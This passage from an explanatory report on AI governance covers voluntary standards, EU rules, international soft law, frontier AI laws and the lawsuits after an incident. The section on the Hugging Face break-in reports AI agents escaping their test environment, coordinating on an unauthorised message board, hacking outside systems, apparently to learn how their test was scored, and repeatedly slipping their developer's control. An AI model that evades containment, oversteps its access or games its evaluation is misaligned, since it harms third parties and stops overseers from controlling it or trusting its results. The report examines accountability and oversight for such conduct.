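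A buyer or insurer can demand compliance with a voluntary standard. A school district could accept bids for an AI tutor only from companies certified to a particular standard, and write the requirement into the contract. If the winning company let its certificate lapse, the district could sue. An insurer could make the same certificate a condition of coverage. These requirements need no legislation, but they bind only companies that want the contract or the insurance.

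### What the main standards ask of a developer

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a design process. A team using it for a companion chatbot would first describe who will use the chatbot and whom else it will affect. The team would then ask those people, or their representatives, questions drawn from moral philosophy: what good and bad consequences would follow if many people used the chatbot, how it might affect their character, and which duties it might lead someone to break. A "value lead" guides the discussion, and the team ranks the values that emerge.

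Suppose friendship ranks highly. The team turns it into a requirement, for example that the chatbot must not discourage users from seeing their friends. It then turns the requirement into a feature, such as not pleading with users who say goodbye. The team records each step so that someone can trace the feature back to the value. The company can still rank friendship below revenue, but an engineer who objects to a labelling rule could point to a written requirement that the rule breaks.

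ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An organisation following the standard writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses how its systems could affect individuals and society. It goes through an annex of 38 controls and must justify leaving any out. It also audits itself, has senior managers review the results, and corrects any problems. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard, usually for three years with annual checks. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

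NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a companion chatbot, governing would include deciding who can stop a release, and mapping would include recognising that teenagers will use it. The company would then measure how users are doing and manage the risks by changing the chatbot or withdrawing it. The framework offers no certification and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

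### Certifying a process or a result

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI, not whether its products are safe, though the two are easy to confuse. Two companion-app companies could both pass the audit even if one cancels a release when 1 percent of test users start seeing less of their friends and the other cancels only at 20 percent, because each has assessed its product's effects, set a limit and kept to it.

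Certifying a result means testing the product against a limit that someone else has set, as in a crash test for cars. This is harder for a chatbot. Suppose a standard requires the chatbot to mention a crisis line whenever a user talks about suicide, and it does so in all 300 test conversations. By a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of tests gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. If users have 100,000 such conversations a year, the chatbot could still fail in almost 1,000 of them. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure, and would have to repeat them whenever the company changed the model. Even then, the test conversations might not resemble real ones.

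A process certificate has the advantage that it can cover a product that changes every month. But it's hard to know whether ISO/IEC 42001 has made any AI products safer. Researchers could detect the modest benefits of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, because the government collected figures on factories' pollution and legal violations. No comparable public record exists of harm from AI products.

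### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which would include an AI tutor that grades pupils, but it leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explains how these standards gain legal effect in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which convene a committee of experts to draft it. The Commission then checks the draft against the law. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

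The experts have been slow to write the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In May 2026 the EU postponed its binding rules for high-risk systems, partly because the voluntary standards weren't ready. Most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

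In October 2026, the standards bodies finally published one of the standards, which covers the quality management systems of AI providers. Reusing ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved time, but the Commission had ruled that out because ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A chatbot that isolates its users without hurting sales might be a small risk under ISO/IEC 42001 and a large one under the Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore can't assume that it meets the Act's requirements.

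The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if a standard is missing or inadequate, though in February it had no plans to do so for AI. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the whole standard-setting system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, and to clarify when it can use common specifications. Four years is still a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old when the Commission made the proposal.

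### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

No harmonised standards exist yet for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 participants and published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Their developers have to assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, report to the EU's AI Office before release, and tell it about serious incidents.

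The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code doesn't change a developer's duties under the Act, which also apply to Meta, but it gives the developer a recognised way to show that it is meeting them. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. But signatories don't get a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide.

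These benefits became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Act's rules on AI models became enforceable, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code now has a regulator that can act when a company fails to do what it promised. A company that leaves the code must still comply with the Act.

### Who writes the standards

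Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee writing the EU's AI standards. It also objected that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for or read the minutes of their meetings.

The committee's make-up is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that, by its own count, 55 percent of the members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be roughly right, because an independent expert may also be a consultant with corporate clients. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter from Oxfam, Transparency International and other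 campaign groups that is mainly about climate standards, warns that overly broad categories can hide "the true weight of commercial interests". Outsiders can't settle the matter because the experts' affiliations are confidential, and even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work is highly technical and that companies will be the standards' main users. It also points out that other interests are represented. A small-business group leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management, the European Trade Union Confederation leads the one on inclusiveness, and a consumer group has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, but its funding is modest. The trade unions receive an average of €366,000 a year for all their work on standards, including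 work unrelated to AI. The Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

Having a seat on a standards committee also matters less if the important choices look purely technical. Suppose a school uses software to detect cheating. Of its 1,000 honest pupils, 800 grew up speaking English and 200 are still learning it. The software wrongly accuses eight pupils in the first group (1 percent) and ten in the second (5 percent), so the overall error rate is 1.8 percent. A standard that limits the overall rate to 2 percent would allow this software, but one that applies the same limit to each group would not. Engineers can measure both rates, but they can't use their technical expertise to decide whether pupils learning English should bear five times the risk of a false accusation.

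Since 1985, the EU has limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left standards to fill in the details. The usual defence is that elected legislators have already made the value choices. The Commission also checks the finished standards, the public can comment on drafts, and the European Parliament or a member state can object formally. These safeguards are useful, but a law that requires a system to be accurate and fair doesn't settle which pupils it may wrongly accuse, so whoever writes the test has to decide.

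American politicians have also noticed that technical documents contain value judgments. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Any disagreement about whether those topics belong there is partly about values.

Secrecy is the European system's greatest weakness. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency "a key principle" of standard-setting. A year later it told the Ombudsman that it must refuse to release drafting documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which hold the copyright. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards, but the Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts because they have no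 legal effect. That may be correct, but people who see only the finished standard learn about its value choices too late to influence them.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry after finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the content of standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her inquiry covered the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence on the committee. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would help to answer that and would take little effort, though some experts might become less candid.

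### Principles that governments have agreed

Governments have also adopted soft law on AI, meaning rules or principles that aren't legally binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, agreed on AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation that all 193 of its member states adopted. In 2023 the G7 group of large advanced economies published a code of conduct for developers under its Hiroshima AI Process. The table compares these texts with the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a treaty.

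| Text | What it asks | How anyone follows it up | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Governments and developers should promote AI that is fair, transparent, safe and accountable | The OECD reviews national policies | No formal penalty |
| UNESCO recommendation | Governments should assess AI's ethical effects and protect human rights | Governments report on their own progress | No formal penalty |
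| G7 Hiroshima code | Developers of advanced AI should take 11 actions, such as testing models and reporting incidents | Companies answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers | No formal penalty |
| New Delhi declaration | Governments should cooperate, mainly through voluntary initiatives | No formal monitoring | No formal penalty |
| Council of Europe convention | States that join must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States report to a conference of the parties | A dispute between states, which they try to settle by negotiation |

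Soft law can influence binding law. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention now use almost the same words. This helps a company that sells in several countries, since a product that counts as AI in one is likely to count in another. However, agreeing on a definition is easier than agreeing on what companies must do.

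There is less evidence that the principles have changed what developers do. Dozens of countries have used UNESCO's method for assessing their readiness for AI, but it covers a government's laws and institutions, not the products that people use. The Hiroshima code comes closest to monitoring companies. Its reporting scheme opened in February 2025, and 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD publishes their answers but doesn't verify them. Developers with something to hide can decline to take part, and even those that describe their tests in detail might have run the same tests without the code.

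Broad support for a declaration can also be a sign that it requires little. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which did not require any of them to change a law.

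### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Its convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, but it was not yet in force in late October 2026. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member.

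States that join must apply the convention to their own public authorities and to companies acting for them. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a state can either apply the convention's principles to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create. It must declare which it will do, and can change its choice later. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so ratification probably adds little to what developers already have to do there.

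The convention also has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover national defence, so it wouldn't have resolved the dispute over Anthropic's ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so whether the convention would cover a similar incident might depend on whether it put people's private data at risk.

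Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared successive drafts and found that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The committee that first proposed a treaty had argued for keeping it general because detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join a general treaty. The last reason looks weaker now, since no individual state had ratified the convention two years after it opened for signature.

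Stoyanova does not think general wording makes the duties weak. States must interpret them consistently with human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when deciding cases. Someone harmed by a chatbot might therefore use the convention's principles to argue that a government had failed to protect them. The case would be against the government, however, so it would affect the chatbot's developer only if the government then changed its law.

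## What binding law adds and where it falls short

A treaty reaches developers only through national law. Unlike a company's promise, national law can cover companies that would never have signed, force developers to hand over information, make a breach cost them more than they gain from it, and make them compensate the people they harm. In the example of two companion-app companies that pledge a month of testing, a law would also bind the third company, which never signed and took customers from both. But wider coverage alone would achieve little, because each company would still profit from skipping the tests if nobody checked.

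### Three laws for the largest developers

The European Union, California and New York have each passed binding rules for the companies that train the most capable models. The table shows each law's strictest duties. An operation is one arithmetic step in training, so the number of operations roughly measures how much computing power a developer used.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
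|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers as in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Close to California's, plus filings with a new state office |
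| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU also places lighter duties on developers of smaller general-purpose models, who must document how they made the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The EU did not change these dates when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems in May 2026.

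Europe's law has the most force of the three. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict or recall it. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whether or not it signed the code of practice.

New York's law was much tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The amended law dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and copied much of its text from California's law.

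### How California enforces a company's own promises

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it will do about that risk, how it protects the model's weights and how it handles dangers from models it uses internally. The developer must then follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about whether it is doing so. The law does not specify which tests a developer must run.

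Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside teams will test any model with advanced hacking abilities before release, then releases one that only one team has tested. Before 2026, the company risked bad publicity. Now the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, even if the model never hurts anybody, because breaking the promise is the violation. If the promise was unclear, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge would decide what it meant, rather than the developer.

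A developer can still write a weaker framework, or weaken an existing one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can also leave its more ambitious promises out of the framework that the law enforces. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic announced a separate framework for SB 53 and said it would keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. Separating them makes sense, because a company that can be penalised for breaking ambitious promises may stop making them. But it means the public can't assume that California enforces a developer's best-known promises.

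The penalty is small too. In the earlier example, a company gained $2 million a year by skipping its month of testing. A single $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it even if it was certain to be caught. The attorney general might prove several violations, and a company could lose customers if it was found to have lied about safety. But for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales.

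### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were running on experimental models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

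OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, but the law probably didn't require it to. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, explains that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents". These are mostly events that kill or injure people or do damage on a catastrophic scale, but they also include some cases in which a model's deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and the company didn't disclose either incident until outside researchers found it.

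The EU's law might not have helped either. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and these models were experimental. But the Commission expects developers of the most capable models to manage risks throughout a model's life, so a regulator could argue that the duty starts before the model goes on the market.

Officials therefore relied on older powers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that pressed the company for answers. California issued subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during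 testing. California obtained that figure through a general power to investigate businesses rather than through any frontier AI law, but says it still lacks the details it would need to work out what went wrong.

### What the lawsuits have to prove

Hugging Face is the most obvious plaintiff. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but that his company would not sue at that time (Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026). He asked OpenAI to release the records of what its agents did and to make a $100 million commitment (The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). OpenAI has no legal duty to do either unless a court orders it or the companies make a contract.

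Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's argument. California's computer crime law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system "to be accessed". Under another California law, in force since January 2026, a company that develops or uses AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as OpenAI might otherwise do.

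That law closes Matthias's responsibility gap for one kind of excuse, but it doesn't make OpenAI automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The court may have to decide whether knowing that agents were misbehaving is enough, even if OpenAI didn't know they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

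LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue, since the hacking law gives that right to the owner of the computer or data. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation meets this requirement if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice it is suing over, which may help campaign groups. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

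California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without showing a loss of his own. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and Vinyas (2026) sorts the claims into two groups in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. Neither group relies on SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 offers only its modest penalty, whereas under the older laws Bonta can ask a judge to order changes at the company and make it surrender profits.

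The first group is unfair competition, which includes deceiving the public. Here the state has to prove that OpenAI's safety statements were likely to mislead people, but not that the company meant to mislead them or that anybody relied on the statements. OpenAI had said that it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that it removed safeguards during tests, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. If he can prove this, he has a good case, and winning would give legal force to OpenAI's voluntary promises, although a cautious company might respond by promising less.

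The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with health, property or the use of public resources that affects a considerable number of people. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. This claim looks harder to prove, because the agents interfered with particular systems, while most Californians have so far suffered only a risk. There is a precedent for suing over a widespread danger. Local governments in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and won on a nuisance claim, but they didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million.

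OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point could also count against OpenAI, because if every laboratory knew that models behave like this, an attack was easier to foresee. A whole industry can also be careless, as a court found in 1932 when it ruled against a tugboat owner whose boats had no radios. The improvements matter more to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI was at fault in July.

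The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If each misleading message to a customer counted, it could owe hundreds of millions. A California appeals court imposed a penalty of that size in 2022, when it ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

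Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's summary, makes the most practical objection, that the case will probably move too slowly to matter unless the state seeks an interim court order. OpenAI will have replaced the models in question long before a trial ends.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Liability for damages works best when the developer can pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It will therefore spend too little on prevention, even if courts work perfectly.

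Insurance could narrow the gap, because an insurer would charge a careless developer more. But Anthropic warned investors, in the filing for its planned share sale, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Four campaign groups quote this warning in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It required reactor operators to carry insurance, had the government cover further losses, and capped what operators could owe. Operators now pay into a common pool after a serious accident. This arrangement guarantees victims some money, though the cap also weakens the incentive to be careful.

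To be compensated, victims also need someone to sue. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability doesn't cover AI agents that have no owner. If an agent runs on a downloaded model and is paid for with stolen money, its victims might have nobody to take to court. They could try to sue the company that published the weights, but would have to connect it to a harm several steps later. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was unusually easy to identify because it ran the agents on its own systems.

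### Laws that companies ignored

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that screens job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 20 divided by 40, or 0.5. The employer must publish that ratio, but the law doesn't require it to stop using the tool.

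Few employers seem to have done even that. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. From outside, an employer that concluded it was exempt looks the same as one that ignored the law. An employer whose tool has a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, because publishing the ratio would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination.

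The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which isn't surprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

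Small fines probably don't fully explain the low compliance with the city's law. Its fines start at up to $500, but companies have also openly broken European privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met the minimum legal requirements it tested for. A large fine, *F*, doesn't help much when *p*, the chance of getting caught, is close to zero.

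It's too early to know whether developers will obey the frontier laws better than employers obeyed the city's. By early December 2026, California's law had been in force for 11 months, the EU had been able to impose fines for four, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. One advantage of the frontier laws is that a regulator has perhaps a dozen large developers to watch instead of thousands of employers. But the most important facts, such as what happened in an internal test, are much harder to see from outside than a missing web page.

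### Objections to binding rules

The usual complaint about binding law is that rules go out of date before they apply. The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add a chapter after ChatGPT appeared the following year. The EU has since given the Commission power to change the Act's computing threshold without a new law. California avoids the problem by letting each developer write its own framework, but a developer that can easily update its framework can also easily weaken it.

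Thresholds based on training operations also miss some models that matter. Engineers estimate a model's training operations as six times its active parameters times the number of text fragments it trained on. DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but California's attorney general can't. A companion app that runs on a far smaller model than DeepSeek's can still harm a lonely teenager, so it needs a different law, such as California's on companion chatbots.

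The threshold for reporting incidents is easier to fix. Aviation authorities require airlines to report serious incidents as well as crashes, because a near miss can reveal a fault that could later cause a crash. Legislators could make unauthorised break-ins by AI agents reportable as near misses, a rule that would have covered the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems. They would have to accept many more reports, including some trivial ones.

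Small companies have better grounds to complain about broad laws than about the frontier laws. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that European privacy law drove about a third of available apps off Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have had little value. Still, a big company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many more customers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small developer with a dangerous model escapes most of them.

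Developers that moved abroad to escape a strict law would still have to follow the EU's rules if they offered their models in Europe, and leaving a large market is expensive. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, added privacy information and age checks, and returned within about a month. China, another possible destination, has required public chatbots to pass security assessments since 2023. Relocation is a bigger concern for models that people can download from anywhere, and for internal testing, which a company could move to a country with weaker rules.

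Compliance may also replace judgement. An engineer who has completed the required tests may stop asking what else could go wrong, and a manager may treat the completed form as permission to release. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) proposes personal liability as a remedy. Tsetis, who founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, says a manager can learn from a checklist what to test, whereas personal liability "makes you worry about what isn't on the list". He thinks company penalties become "just another line item". He would punish executives for knowingly shipping dangerous systems, ignoring their safety teams or hiding problems, but not for every failure.

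American food and drug law goes further than that. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't. He was fined $250. Park's case is a better model for companies where warnings don't reach the top, because executives are safer not hearing about a danger if the law punishes only those who knew. The Florida Attorney General is already trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm from ChatGPT, though Florida alleges reckless and wilful conduct, not just a failure to fix something within his power.

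### What developers ask for and what Congress may pass

Developers have both resisted binding rules and asked for them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, they left room for legislation. In November, OpenAI answered California's suit by saying it wanted to help "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, since a company that wants to spend longer on testing gains from a rule that makes its competitors do the same.

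A large company can also want a weak national rule to replace stricter state ones, so the details of the law it supports matter more than its request for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic also described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

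Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer must do first:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
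- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing what was missing in the Hugging Face case. Under the Act, an evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and Hugging Face could have claimed compensation without proving what OpenAI knew. Schiff's approval rule applies at release, which would have been too late because the models did their damage during testing.

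President Trump may veto any of them. In early November he said that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but they would need two-thirds of each to override a veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law that January, most of its measures wouldn't apply until 18 months later, in mid-2028.
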